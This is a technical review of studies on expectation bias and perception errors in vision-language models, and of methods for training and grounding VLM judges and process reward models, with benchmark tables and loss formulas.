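A model that has seen thousands of four-legged dogs can usually give the right number of legs without counting. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made pictures for which this fails by adding a leg to animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo, and a row or column to a chessboard. They tested five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

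Image generators produced the pictures of animals and logos, and people removed poor or debatable ones. Code produced the other pictures. The set has 464 distinct pictures, each at three sizes. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" All five models answered every question about the unmodified versions correctly, so they recognised the subjects and knew the usual numbers.

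| Subject | Change | Mean accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Car and shoe logos | Altered points, circles, stripes or curves | 6.1% | 9.3% |
| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% | 44.1% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 4.8% |
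| Optical illusions | Half modified to reverse the answer | 50.9% | 54.3% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 34.5% |

The average over the seven subjects is 17.05%, but it falls to 11.4% without the illusions. The illusions raise the average because they use yes/no questions, on which a random guess would score 50%, and because half of the illusions are in their original form.

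Of all answers, right and wrong, 75.7% matched the one Vo and colleagues had predicted from common knowledge or the surrounding pattern. Among wrong answers about animals, 94.1% gave the normal number of legs. Among wrong answers about the patterned grids, 56.0% gave the answer expected from the neighbouring cells. These grids were new, so the models can't have memorised them. An expectation can therefore come from the rest of the picture as well as from training.

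Vo and colleagues also asked the models yes-or-no questions, which resemble a judge's task, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" or the equivalent for other subjects. The models always answered correctly for the original pictures, but only 25.1% of the time for the altered ones. If they had been judging these as claims, they would have accepted every true claim and about 75% of the false ones.

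Asking the models to be careful made little difference. Asking them to double-check their answers raised average accuracy by 2.7 points, and telling them to rely only on what is visible raised it by 1.9. By contrast, challenging Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on CountBench raised its accuracy by about 9 points. The prompts and models differ, but a second look may well help less when the first answer came from a strong expectation about the image. Repeated sampling didn't help much either. Over five runs, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave their most common answer 92.8% of the time, so a majority vote would usually repeat the mistake.

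### How much of this is expectation?

Several results support Vo and colleagues' explanation. Removing the background, which leaves fewer clues to what the subject is, raised average accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1% and roughly halved the share of expected answers. Printing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. Resizing the pictures had little effect.

They also trained a probe to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals using the internal states of a small version of LLaVA-OneVision. The probe was 95.3% accurate on the vision encoder's output and 89.1% accurate at the language model's last layer. The full model was 49.7% accurate, and its answer was "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. Information about the extra leg evidently reached the language model without changing the answer.

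Vo and colleagues made five-legged animals by editing generated pictures, so the probe may have relied partly on other traces left by the editing. Their test with four or five plain rectangles avoids this problem. On that test, the probe scored above 98% at every stage, while the model scored 65.5%. The model did better than it had on animals, as one would expect if familiar subjects make counting harder, but its score is still poor for a task with no familiar answer to default to.

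Another experiment shows more clearly that expectation is only part of the problem. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini labelled examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, along with a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the animal's usual number of legs fell from 97.3% to 13.0%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%, because the model mostly gave other wrong numbers instead.

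GPT-4.1 did much better with the same help, rising from 9.5% to 60.8%. But 68 of the 91 animals had five legs, the same number as in one of the examples. A model that always answered "five" after reading the hint would have scored 75%, so this gain doesn't show that GPT-4.1 started counting.

Vo and colleagues report similarly poor results for GPT-5 and Grok-4. Larger models may not do better, since the larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL gave the expected but wrong answer more often than the smaller ones. Two models trained to count, Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, averaged 36.0% accuracy, about twice the main five models' average but still low.

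### Boxes that the answer ignores

Probes require access to a model's internal state, which the developers of closed models don't provide. Ding and colleagues distinguish errors in seeing from errors in answering using only ordinary prompts. They ask the model to draw a box around every instance of an object, such as each leg of a pig. They also replace the picture with a written description that includes the count and ask the original question again. If the model draws the boxes correctly and answers correctly from the description, but answers incorrectly from the picture, they classify the error as "seen but not used".

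They applied this to 332 counting questions about the edited pictures from Vo and colleagues' set. The models were Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which are newer than those in the original study but probably much smaller than most of them. Both answered every question correctly from the text, but their accuracy from the pictures at low resolution was 4.2% and 7.8%.

| Outcome | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
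|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right number of boxes | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Right answer, wrong number of boxes | 2.1% | 6.9% |
| Wrong answer, right number of boxes | 26.5% | 3.6% |
| Wrong answer, wrong number of boxes | 69.3% | 88.6% |

The third row is the clearest evidence that a model can locate every leg and still give the familiar number. But the last row is much larger, and Ding and colleagues classify it as a failure to see. This classification seems to conflict with Vo and colleagues' view that the encoder supplies the information and the language model overrides it.

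The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the language model also produces the boxes. A model biased toward four legs may draw four boxes on a five-legged pig even if its encoder represented all five legs. The table could therefore understate the effect of that bias. It could also overstate the effect a little, since Ding and colleagues checked only the number of boxes on these pictures, not whether each box was on a leg.

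Their main measure is how often the model's answer changed between a picture and its edited copy, counting only pairs for which it drew different numbers of boxes. They also applied this measure to BEAF, a set of photographs paired with copies from which one object had been erased. The question there is whether the object is present. In a second version of each test, they gave the model its own boxes before the question.

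| Model | Erased object, asked directly | Erased object, boxes first | Edited count, asked directly | Edited count, boxes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.2% | 99.7% | 10.9% | 60.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.0% | 99.0% | 24.6% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.2% | 100% | 19.6% | 65.2% |

A model's answer usually changes along with the boxes when an object is removed from a photograph, but the answer usually stays the same when a familiar thing gains or loses a part. The larger Qwen model has the same problem as the smaller one. Step-by-step reasoning raised the two smaller models' scores on edited counts by only 3 to 6 points.

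Giving a model its own boxes before it answers makes the answer depend on them, which helps only if the boxes are right. At high resolution, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the edited pictures from 8.1% to 29.8%, but InternVL3.5-8B's fell from 10.5% to 7.2%. Giving the boxes first also did harm on BEAF, where Qwen3-VL-8B sometimes drew a box where the erased object used to be. The model answered 46.7% of these questions correctly when asked directly, but answered "yes" to all of them when given the box.

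Ding and colleagues also asked the counting questions without a picture. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the familiar count for only 16.6% of them, compared with 75.9% when it had the edited picture. The model needs the picture to identify the object, such as a pig, before it can expect the usual count, such as four legs. This undermines a common check, in which researchers replace an image with a blank one and treat a changed answer as proof that the model used the image. A grey image changed 94.6% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on this set, although the model was hardly using the detail needed to count correctly.

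### Reward models that learn from the text alone

*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) describes text-only shortcuts, which are patterns in wording that predict which answer people preferred. If the preferred answers in a training set tend to be longer or more cautious, a reward model can learn to favour length or caution without using the images.

The paper tests for shortcuts by removing the images. In one setting, the reward model trains on questions and answers alone. In the other, an already trained reward model scores test answers without the images. The shortcuts achieve high accuracy on new pairs from the same source as the training data but do poorly on pairs from other sources. A developer who tests a reward model only on held-out pairs from its own dataset could therefore mistake a shortcut for the ability to check an image.

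The standard training loss helps explain why a shortcut can persist. When the better answer leads by $d$ points, the strength of the training signal is $1 - \sigma(d)$, which is 0.5 when there is no lead. If wording alone gives the better answer a lead of 4 points, the signal falls to 0.018. The model then learns almost nothing from the pair, even if it has never used the image. It learns to use the image mainly from pairs in which the wording favours neither answer or favours the worse one.

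This would explain why Li, Fan and colleagues' scorer did worse than chance after training on captions that differed in style as well as in facts. It could also be part of why VisualPRM-8B performs much better on wrong sums than on wrong relations, although unreliable training labels are another possible cause. *The Devil Is in the Details* doesn't separate objects, counts and positions, so it can't show which is affected most.

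Removing the image is a more useful test here than in Ding and colleagues' experiment, because the two tests are meant to detect opposite results. If a reward model still picks the better answer without the image, the wording alone must be enough to identify that answer. A change in its choices shows that it used something in the image, but not necessarily the fact in question.

### Viewpoint and depth

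The studies above mostly concern counting and whether an object is present. None of them uses probes or boxes to find out where a judgment about "left of" or "behind" goes wrong, so the causes of relation errors are less certain.

Some of these errors may occur even when the model has located both objects correctly. A model will give inconsistent answers, as Chen, Wei and Liao found existing models do, if it switches between the camera's frame of reference and that of a person in the picture. Better resolution wouldn't fix this. Alghisi and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes poor spatial reasoning to the scarcity and ambiguity of spatial prepositions in large training sets. If captions use "left" without making clear whose left is meant, a model has little opportunity to learn the difference.

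Depth is difficult for another reason, which is that an object's width in a picture is proportional to its real width divided by its distance from the camera. A 10 cm wide cup at 1 metre therefore looks as wide as a 20 cm cup at 2 metres. To tell which is further away, a model needs other clues, such as one object partly covering another, or knowledge of how large such objects usually are. This prior expectation will mislead the model when a picture contains a toy car or an unusually large cup.

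Models seem to be weak in both areas. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier benchmarks in which VLMs struggled with orientation, viewpoint and depth. Those results don't show at which stage the errors occur. To find out, researchers could give a model the objects' positions and distances as text, state the frame of reference, and ask the same question again. Any errors that remained could not be caused by the image.

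### From answering questions to judging answers

The best-supported cause depends on the kind of claim. Errors about whether an object is present seem to come mostly from misperceiving the image. On the BEAF questions, 11.8% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers were wrong and had incorrect bounding boxes, while only 2.1% were wrong despite correct boxes. Expectations about what a scene usually contains also play some part. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 79.7%, and in one case the model inferred that an erased horse was present because the picture showed a mounted police officer.

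Count errors can come from coarse images, poor use of the model's internal state, or expectation. Expectation is the main cause when a familiar object has an unusual number of parts. For location errors, the evidence points to low resolution. On V*, Qwen3-VL-8B drew its box in the right place for 25.1% of questions, and for 69.1% when given more visual tokens. InternVL3.5-8B did so for only 2.1% even at the higher resolution but still answered most of the questions correctly, so a misplaced box doesn't always mean that the model missed the object. Judgments about relations between objects may suffer from all of these problems and from confusion about the frame of reference. Text-only shortcuts can affect any type of claim, but only in evaluators trained on preference data.

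Apart from the work on reward models, these studies tested models that answer questions, often small ones, and none tested a frontier model from 2026. It is reasonable to infer that the results apply to judges, because a judge is often the same VLM with a different prompt, and the yes/no questions about altered animals and logos are close to what a judge does. But a judge also reads an answer that states a number, which could lead it to check the picture more closely or reinforce the number it already expected.

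The second possibility is more worrying, because the model that wrote the answer may have the same bias as the judge. If both are biased toward dogs having four legs, one will write "four" for a five-legged dog and the other will accept it. Photographs rarely show such animals, but image generators often get anatomy wrong. Researchers could test this by giving judges Vo and colleagues' altered pictures, each with two answers that are identical except that one gives the usual number and the other the correct one.

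## Trials of training evaluators on visual errors

Developers can try to correct a judge's biases, such as treating every dog as four-legged, by training it on false claims labelled as false. Labelling by hand is slow. *VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that thirteen people took three days to label 26,950 solution steps for VisualProcessBench. At that rate, the two million steps in VisualPRM-8B's training data would have taken about 2,900 person-days. Most training labels therefore come from an automatic procedure, and an evaluator trained on them can learn that procedure's mistakes.

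### Labels based on the final answer

VisualPRM's labels come from Monte Carlo rollouts, the method of sampling continuations from each step. Wang and colleagues had a model finish the solution 16 times from each step $i$. The step's score is

$$mc_i = \frac{\text{continuations that reach the right answer}}{\text{continuations sampled}}.$$

They labelled a step correct if its score was above zero, so one success in 16 was enough.

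Suppose a diagram has arrows from A to B, from A to C and from C to D, and the question asks how many arrows are on the shortest route from A to D. The first step of a solution wrongly says that B points to A. The rest of the solution doesn't need that arrow. It follows the arrows from A to C and from C to D and correctly answers "two", so the false step can get a perfect score.

A false step can also be labelled correct when the answer depends on it. If the only route runs through B, the model will conclude in most continuations that there is no route, but in a few it may re-examine the picture or guess. If each continuation has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, the chance that at least one of 16 will is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81%. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing alone would get a false step labelled correct 99% of the time.

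Rollouts can also mark a step as incorrect when it looks true. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the question asks for the date in a letter that contains "11/20". The first step only introduces the steps that follow, but it counts as correct because one continuation in 16 succeeded. The final step gives the answer "11/20" but scored zero, perhaps because the date is written differently in the reference answer.

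Requiring more successes before labeling a step correct made VisualPRM slightly worse. When Wang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to 0.25, macro-F1 on VisualProcessBench fell from 62.0 to 60.2. A likely reason is that a step's score also depends on how hard the question is. If a model solves a question only one time in ten, even a true step will rarely lead to more than four successes in 16, so the 0.25 threshold would usually label it wrong.

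The rollout method labeled only about 10% of the training steps as wrong. In VisualProcessBench, people labeled 32% of the steps as wrong, excluding those they considered neutral. The two sets contain different questions and solutions, so the gap doesn't measure how many errors the rollout method missed, but a lower rate is what one would expect from such a lenient rule.

Even so, an evaluator can learn something useful from these labels. InternVL2.5-8B, an ordinary judge the same size as VisualPRM, judged most steps correct and had an F1 of only 19.2 on wrong steps. Its macro-F1 was 48.0, 14 points below VisualPRM's. *InternVL3* (2025) then used VisualPRM-8B to choose among a newer model family's answers.

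Developers still train on rollout labels. Ghasemlou used them in *Auditable Step Verification for Vision-Language Reasoning* to train VisualSPARK, a process reward model that writes a rationale before each verdict, and reports a macro-F1 of 81.3%. That score isn't comparable with VisualPRM's 62.0 because the two models judged different steps. If VisualSPARK's test labels also come from rollouts, a step that misread an arrow without affecting the answer would count as correct in the test too.

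### Labels from a stronger model

Developers can avoid rollouts by asking a stronger model to judge the answer directly. In *LLaVA-Critic*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 113,000 judging examples on 46,000 images. About 73,000 are single answers, each with a score and an explanation from GPT-4o. The other 40,000 are answer pairs. The preferences came from people for about 15,000 pairs and from GPT-4V's ratings for the rest, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations. For one pair describing a toy-sized train in a park, GPT-4o's explanation supports the answer that correctly gives the train four cars instead of six.

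Xiong and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision, an open VLM, on these examples. Li, Wei and colleagues then tested the 7-billion-parameter version on VL-RewardBench.

| Judge (2024) | Accuracy | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 38.2% | |
| LLaVA-Critic, comparing two answers | 47.4% | +9.2 |
| LLaVA-Critic, scoring each answer separately | 52.9% | +14.7 |

The larger gain is less impressive than it looks because it only takes the model from well below chance to slightly above it. One of the four models that filtered the benchmark's pairs was closely related to LLaVA-OneVision-7B, so the starting score was probably artificially low. Any training that made the model's verdicts differ from the related model's, even at random, would have moved its score towards 50%. The VLFeedback and RLHF-V datasets supplied pairs for both the training data and VL-RewardBench, so the model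 may also have seen some of the test pairs during training.

MLLM-as-a-Judge, an earlier benchmark with human judgments, provides better evidence. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's agreement with people on answer pairs, excluding ties, from 55.0% to 68.9%, but raised the 72-billion-parameter model's only from 70.1% to 71.5%. GPT-4o scored 73.6%, so the larger model may have had little left to learn from its judgments.

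Scoring answers separately worked better for hallucination, by 9.1 points, while comparing them worked better for reasoning. LLaVA-Critic's training set had nearly twice as many single answers as pairs, which may explain some of its advantage when scoring answers separately. Khan and colleagues tested much stronger judges from 2026 and found comparison more reliable, although their measure also had problems.

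*Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (Ong, Pala et al., 2025) used a stronger model to label individual steps. GPT-4.1 wrote solutions that first describe the image and then reason about it, and o4-mini judged each step given the image, the question and the earlier steps. About 17% of the 1.32 million steps had errors, and 86% of those errors were in describing the image. Rollout labels are least trustworthy for these description steps.

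Ong and colleagues also computed rollout labels, which agreed with o4-mini's on only about 20% of incorrect samples. Reward models trained on o4-mini's labels selected answers better than those trained on rollout labels, so o4-mini's labels were probably more useful. Those labels may still contain systematic errors, since o4-mini almost always miscounted the legs of Vo and colleagues' altered animals. If o4-mini labels "the dog has four legs" as true for a five-legged dog, the reward model will learn the same mistake.

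To test whether their models could detect perception errors, Ong and colleagues took 1,000 correct descriptions of puzzle images and had GPT-4.1 make one subtle change to each. The models then judged all 2,000 original and altered descriptions.

| Model | F1, 3 billion parameters | F1, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.8 | 56.3 |
| Trained without perception errors | 33.3 | 33.3 |
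| Trained with perception errors | 66.8 | 70.3 |

An evaluator that passes every description gets an F1 of 66.7 for the correct ones and 0 for the wrong ones, for an average of 33.3. The models in the middle row did this. They were trained only on reasoning errors, with no wrong descriptions labelled as wrong, and this training made them worse at detecting perception errors. The gain over the untrained models is a fairer measure of the method, and it is 14 points for the larger model and 20 for the smaller one.

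### Planted errors and matching styles

Researchers can also create false claims, so the labels don't depend on a model noticing the errors. TLDR (2024) uses synthetic errors to train a reward model that scores each word, which lets it mark a single wrong colour or number in an otherwise good answer. ViCrit (2025) rewards a VLM for finding one error planted in a caption. Self-improving judges (2025) make their own labelled pairs, which reduces the need for a stronger teacher. However, a judge that misperceives an image may also mislabel its own examples.

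*DT2IT-MRM* argues that reward models trained on planted errors generalise poorly because they learn the pattern of the edits. For example, an editing model might tend to replace common words with rarer ones. A reward model could then reject the rarer word without using the image, and it would miss natural errors that lack this pattern.

Ordinary preference data can have a similar problem if the better answers usually come from a stronger model with a recognisable style. In the *DT2IT-MRM* pipeline, a single model therefore writes all the initial answers to a given question. GPT-5.2, which has the correct answer, scores them twice, once side by side and once separately. A pair enters the training set only if both rounds rank its answers the same way, which reduces the effect of the order in which they are shown.

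When all the answers to a question are good, the pipeline adds noise to the image and has the same model answer again. The new answer should have much the same style as the good ones but contain mistakes that the model makes when an image is unclear. Such mistakes are closer to natural perception errors than a changed word is. If all the answers are poor, a randomly chosen stronger model writes a better one using the correct answer. The random choice prevents any single style from marking the good answers.

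The developers then used their reward model to find doubtful labels in five public datasets, corrected or removed them, and retrained the model on the result. Their final training set had 929,000 pairs. The reward model, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, had an overall accuracy of 83.5% on VL-RewardBench, against 82.2% for *BaseReward*. The difference is about 16 of the 1,247 pairs.

Four of the five public datasets also supplied pairs for VL-RewardBench. The developers removed overlapping examples from their training data, but the benchmark still isn't fully independent, because the remaining examples come from the same sources and may be worded similarly. A gain of roughly 9% over the previous best result on Multimodal RewardBench is stronger evidence that the method generalises. Both scores combine many kinds of error, so neither shows how much the model improved at counting or locating objects.

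### Labels checked by a program

Gui and colleagues trained RelPRM on scenes from the program that generates RelProcessBench. They started from VisualPRM-8B and trained it on 432,000 solutions with program-checked labels. They mixed in 144,000 of VisualPRM's original solutions to preserve its general reasoning.

The program also separates a new error from the consequences of an old one. If a solution miscounts three squares as two and then correctly adds one to get three, the first step gets a bad label and the second can still get a good one. For a step with label $y$ (1 if true, 0 if false), RelPRM estimates the probability $p$ that the step is true, and the basic loss is

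$$\ell_{\text{label}} = -y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

Giving a false step a 0.9 probability of being correct produces a loss of 2.3, compared with 0.1 for a true step.

A label alone doesn't show the model which part of the picture to use. During training, RelPRM therefore also scores the step on a second version of the picture in which the program has hidden the distractors. This version keeps everything the step depends on. For the claim that the red circle is the largest, it would have to keep all the other circles. If $P_S$ is the model's pair of probabilities for "true" and "false" on the full picture, and $P_T$ is the pair on the simpler version, the extra loss is

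$$\ell_{\text{view}} = w \, D_{\text{KL}}(P_T \,\|\, P_S),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $P_S$ is from $P_T$. The switch $w$ is 1 only if the simpler picture leads the model to the correct label and gives that label a higher probability than the full picture does. Suppose the step is true and the model gives it a probability of 0.6 on the full picture and 0.9 on the simpler one. Training then moves the 0.6 towards 0.9. If the simpler picture had produced 0.4, this loss would be zero.

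Another loss uses the program's target edits, which change whether a sentence such as "E is left of R" is true. Let $z_+$ be the model's score for the sentence with the picture that makes it true, and $z_-$ its score with the picture that makes it false. (These scores are logits, which $\sigma$ converts to probabilities.) The margin loss is

$$\ell_{\text{change}} = \max\bigl(0,\; m - (z_+ - z_-)\bigr), \qquad m = 1.$$

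If the true version scores 0.8 and the false one 0.5, the loss is 0.7, and it reaches zero once the true version scores at least 1 point higher. An evaluator that ignores the picture gives the sentence the same score both times, so its loss stays at 1. An evaluator can't reduce this loss by learning which wordings people prefer, although it can with ordinary answer pairs.

Two further losses discourage irrelevant changes in the score. For a claim $t$, let $\Delta z(t)$ be its score on the edited picture minus its score on the original. If the edit doesn't affect the claim or the evidence for it, the loss is

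$$\ell_{\text{irrelevant}} = \text{SmoothL1}(\Delta z(t)),$$

a penalty that grows with the size of the change. If $t_1$ and $t_2$ are two wordings of the same claim and an edit changes its truth, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{wording}} = \text{SmoothL1}(\Delta z(t_1) - \Delta z(t_2)),$$

so both wordings should respond to the edit by about the same amount. The total, with each term averaged over the examples it applies to, is

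$$L = \ell_{\text{label}} + 0.1\,\ell_{\text{view}} + 0.1\,\ell_{\text{change}} + 0.05\,\ell_{\text{irrelevant}} + 0.05\,\ell_{\text{wording}}.$$

After training, RelPRM needs only the full picture, the question and the solution so far.

### How much the labels contributed

Gui and colleagues trained versions of RelPRM with parts of the method removed. The table gives balanced accuracy for RelProcessBench and macro-F1 for VisualProcessBench.

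| Version | RelProcessBench | VisualProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| VisualPRM-8B | 58.6 | 62.0 |
| Program-checked labels only | 65.1 | 63.2 |
| Labels and simpler pictures | 66.7 | 65.1 |
| Labels and edit-based losses | 67.3 | 64.5 |
| Full RelPRM | 68.4 | 66.2 |

On RelProcessBench, the labels alone account for 6.5 of the 9.8 points gained. On VisualProcessBench they account for 1.2 of 4.2, so the extra losses contributed a larger share of the gain on problems that didn't come from the program.

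Even the 6.5 points may not be due entirely to more accurate labels. The new labels came with new pictures, drawn by the same program that drew the test scenes, so the model was also trained on that style of drawing. Training a model on the same pictures with rollout labels would separate the two effects, but Gui and colleagues report no such ablation.

The extra losses helped most on difficult scenes. Training on labels alone raised the score by 8.3 points on the simplest part of RelProcessBench and by 4.0 on the hardest. The full method added another 2.1 points on the simplest part and 5.0 on the hardest. Of the three edit-based losses, the margin loss mattered most, and removing it lowered the RelProcessBench score by 1.2 points. Removing the wording loss lowered it by only 0.2, which could easily be chance variation between training runs.

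On the 100 questions with one edited relation and one edited calculation, RelPRM ranked 82 relation pairs correctly, compared with VisualPRM's 64. In the least favourable case, the 95% interval for this 18-point gain runs from about 4 to 32 points. The number of calculation pairs ranked correctly rose from 95 to 97. For the triangle with the mislabelled leg, the false description's score fell from 0.963 to 0.426, so it would no longer pass a threshold of 0.8. These questions come from VisualProcessBench, so the improvement extends beyond the program's own drawings.

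RelPRM still makes many mistakes. Its balanced accuracy is 68.4%, so if it were used to compare two models, the measured difference would be about 37% of the true difference, up from 17% with VisualPRM. In a separate comparison, the model judged 87% of steps correctly when the distractors were hidden, so it sometimes misjudged a relation even when little else was in the picture.

### Photographs and new wording

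The strongest evidence for training on specific visual errors comes from drawings. RelPRM's new training scenes are all drawings, and VisualProcessBench consists mostly of mathematical diagrams. Ong and colleagues trained on 290,000 samples, of which about 199,000 come from RAVEN, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, and only about 7,000 from VQAv2, which asks questions about everyday photographs. Their perception test uses puzzle images. LLaVA-Critic and DT2IT-MRM have results on benchmarks that include photographs, but their main scores mix errors about objects with other faults.

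RelPRM's margin loss requires only two pictures for which the same sentence has opposite labels, and they don't have to be drawings. BEAF already provides such pairs for existence claims, by erasing one object from a photograph. For claims about left and right from the camera's viewpoint, a developer could mirror a photograph, which avoids the traces that moving an object would leave. Pairs for counts and depth would be harder to make, because changing either realistically requires editing the scene.

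RelProcessBench also shows how well gains carry over to unfamiliar phrasing. Ong and colleagues trained their larger model, Qwen-VL-PRM-7B, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B without any of Gui and colleagues' scenes. The table compares each trained model with the model it started from.

| Trained model | Gain on new scenes | Gain on new wording | Gain on new combinations of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-PRM-7B | +4.7 | +1.7 | +4.5 |
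| RelPRM-8B | +12.9 | +9.2 | +7.4 |

RelPRM keeps about 70% of its gain when the wording is new, while Qwen-VL-PRM-7B keeps about a third. Training RelPRM on two wordings of every solution may have helped, but the small effect of the wording loss suggests it wasn't the main reason. RelPRM still scores lowest on new wording, at 64.2%. The held-out phrasings follow a fixed grammar, so they vary less than people's descriptions of a scene. A claim such as "the dog's just past her, on the left" could be harder still.

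## Trials of giving evaluators outside evidence

An answer that places a dog "just past her, on the left" contains two claims: the dog is to the left of the woman, and it is further from the camera. Developers can split an answer into simple claims like these and gather outside evidence for each one, instead of training an evaluator on every possible wording. A detector can locate the dog and the woman, and a depth model, which estimates distances from a single photograph, can show which is further away. Other evaluators zoom in on a crop of the image or consult a list of facts that another model extracted from it. The evaluator then accepts the claim, rejects it, or abstains if the evidence is too weak.

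### Splitting an answer into claims

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trace, Verify, and Correct*, prompt a VLM to split responses into claims. From "the lamp is to the right front of the vase", it should extract one claim that the lamp is right of the vase and another that it is closer to the camera. The VLM skips guesses and hypotheticals and records which reasoning step each claim came from. When people checked the claims from 100 responses, it had an F1 of about 92%, with every part of a claim required to match exactly.

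The splitter extracts only claims that the text states, so if a model miscounts the chairs without writing the number down, the method has no claim to check. An invented object is easier to catch, because the method checks that two objects exist before it checks the relation between them.

In *Grounding the Score*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) instead get the visual claims from the solver, the model that writes the solution. Their method, EVPV (explicit visual premise verification), scores step-by-step solutions to visual problems. For each step, the solver writes the fact it took from the image, such as "the radius is 2", or marks the step as not needing the image. In a human-verified audit of 1,780 steps, solvers left out the visual fact for 5.9% of the steps that needed one. The rate was 10.6% for the smallest solver, with 8 billion parameters, and 1.2% for the largest, with 38 billion.

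### How EVPV scores a solution

The solver's facts form a checklist. A second model, the extractor, writes its own list of facts once per problem, using the image and the question but not the solution. EVPV reuses this list for every step and every candidate solution. Each fact in this list is a number (a length, an angle or a count), a relation (such as parallel, equal or adjacent) or a structure (such as a cone on top of a cylinder), and has a confidence between 0 and 1.

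EVPV then gives each checklist claim a support score $p$. For a number, the score is the confidence of the matching fact if the two values differ by less than 15%, and 0 if they differ by more or no fact matches. For a relation, the score is the confidence multiplied by the overlap between the words that name the objects. A claim too vague to classify gets 0.5.

These rules suit geometry better than everyday scenes. A claim of seven chairs gets full support from an extracted count of eight, because the difference is 14.3%. The relation formula also ignores the order of the objects, so "A is greater than B" and "B is greater than A" get the same support.

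The reliability of a solution with $M$ claims is the geometric mean of their support scores:

$$r = \exp\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log(p_j + 10^{-6})\right).$$

A judge or process reward model gives each step a reward between −1 and 1. EVPV leaves the reward unchanged if the step doesn't depend on the image, and otherwise multiplies it by a gate,

$$\alpha(r) = \sigma\bigl(10\,(r - 0.5)\bigr),$$

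where 0.5 is the threshold and 10 sets how sharply the gate closes below it.

Suppose a solution has three visual claims with support scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05. Their ordinary average is 0.62, but their geometric mean is 0.34 because the one very low score pulls it down. The gate is then 0.17, and a reward of 0.8 falls to 0.14.

The false step still has a positive reward, because gating only moves rewards towards zero and never turns them into penalties. The gate also weakens correct penalties. If the judge had caught the false step and given it −0.8, gating would have raised its reward to −0.14. The two well-supported steps also lose most of their reward, because all the visual steps in a solution share one gate.

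When EVPV ranks several solutions, it converts each step's reward $R$ to $(R+1)/2$ and takes the geometric mean over the steps. On this scale, gating lowers the score of a false step that the judge missed from 0.90 to 0.57, which helps a competing solution with reliable claims. But it also raises the score of a false step that the judge caught from 0.10 to 0.43, so it can improve the rank of a solution that the judge had rightly marked down.

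### What the extracted facts contributed

Wang and colleagues attached EVPV to six judges and measured macro-F1 on VisualProcessBench, the set of solution steps with human labels.

| Judge | Alone | With EVPV | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 54.3 | +0.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | 62.8 | 64.9 | +2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.1 | 68.6 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.2 | 60.0 | +2.8 |
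| Qwen3-VL-30B | 58.2 | 59.3 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.5 | 65.5 | +6.9 |

The gate probably contributed nothing to these gains. A step passes if its reward is above zero, and the gate multiplies the reward by a positive number, which can't change its sign. But with EVPV attached, each judge also received the extracted facts, which could change its verdict directly.

Wang and colleagues trained the extractor on facts that Qwen3-VL-235B itself wrote while it had access to the correct solutions. The extractor may therefore write facts in a form that suits this judge especially well, which could explain part of the judge's unusually large gain.

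Wang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier, which scored 67.5 with the full method, only slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Its score fell to 62.1 without the extracted facts and to 59.8 when they shuffled the facts so that the relations were wrong. Deleting facts from the list reduced the score to 35.8, below the score of about 40 that an evaluator would get by accepting every step. An incomplete list can evidently be worse than no list, perhaps because the verifier treats a missing fact as evidence against a claim.

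In another test, they changed a growing fraction of the fields in the extracted facts and kept everything else the same. Scores fell steadily for every judge. This is good evidence that the judges used the content of the facts and didn't merely benefit from a longer prompt.

All of this evidence comes from exam-style visual problems. Wang and colleagues trained the extractor and the verifier only on geometry and table problems, and the relation vocabulary doesn't include "left of" or "behind". Applying EVPV to a kitchen photograph would require new relations and new training data.

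### Verifiers that call tools

In *GroundCount*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) asked five VLMs, none larger than 4 billion parameters, yes/no counting questions about images. Accuracy ranged from 64.0% to 74.7% with the question alone, but from 33.1% to 53.3% when the prompt included an incorrect description of the image. An evaluator could be misled in the same way, because the answer it judges may be incorrect.

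*TIM-PRM* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this with a process reward model that separates the visual question from the claim. The model first plans how to check a step. If it needs visual evidence, it sends an open question to a tool and compares the reply with the step before giving a verdict. For the step "The graph is a parabola", the question is "What is the shape of the graph?" Hayes and colleagues' evaluator hides the prompt from its VLM for the same reason.

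On VisualProcessBench, this helped a small model much more than a larger one:

| Size | Plain Qwen3-VL judge | TIM-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | 61.1 | 61.7 |

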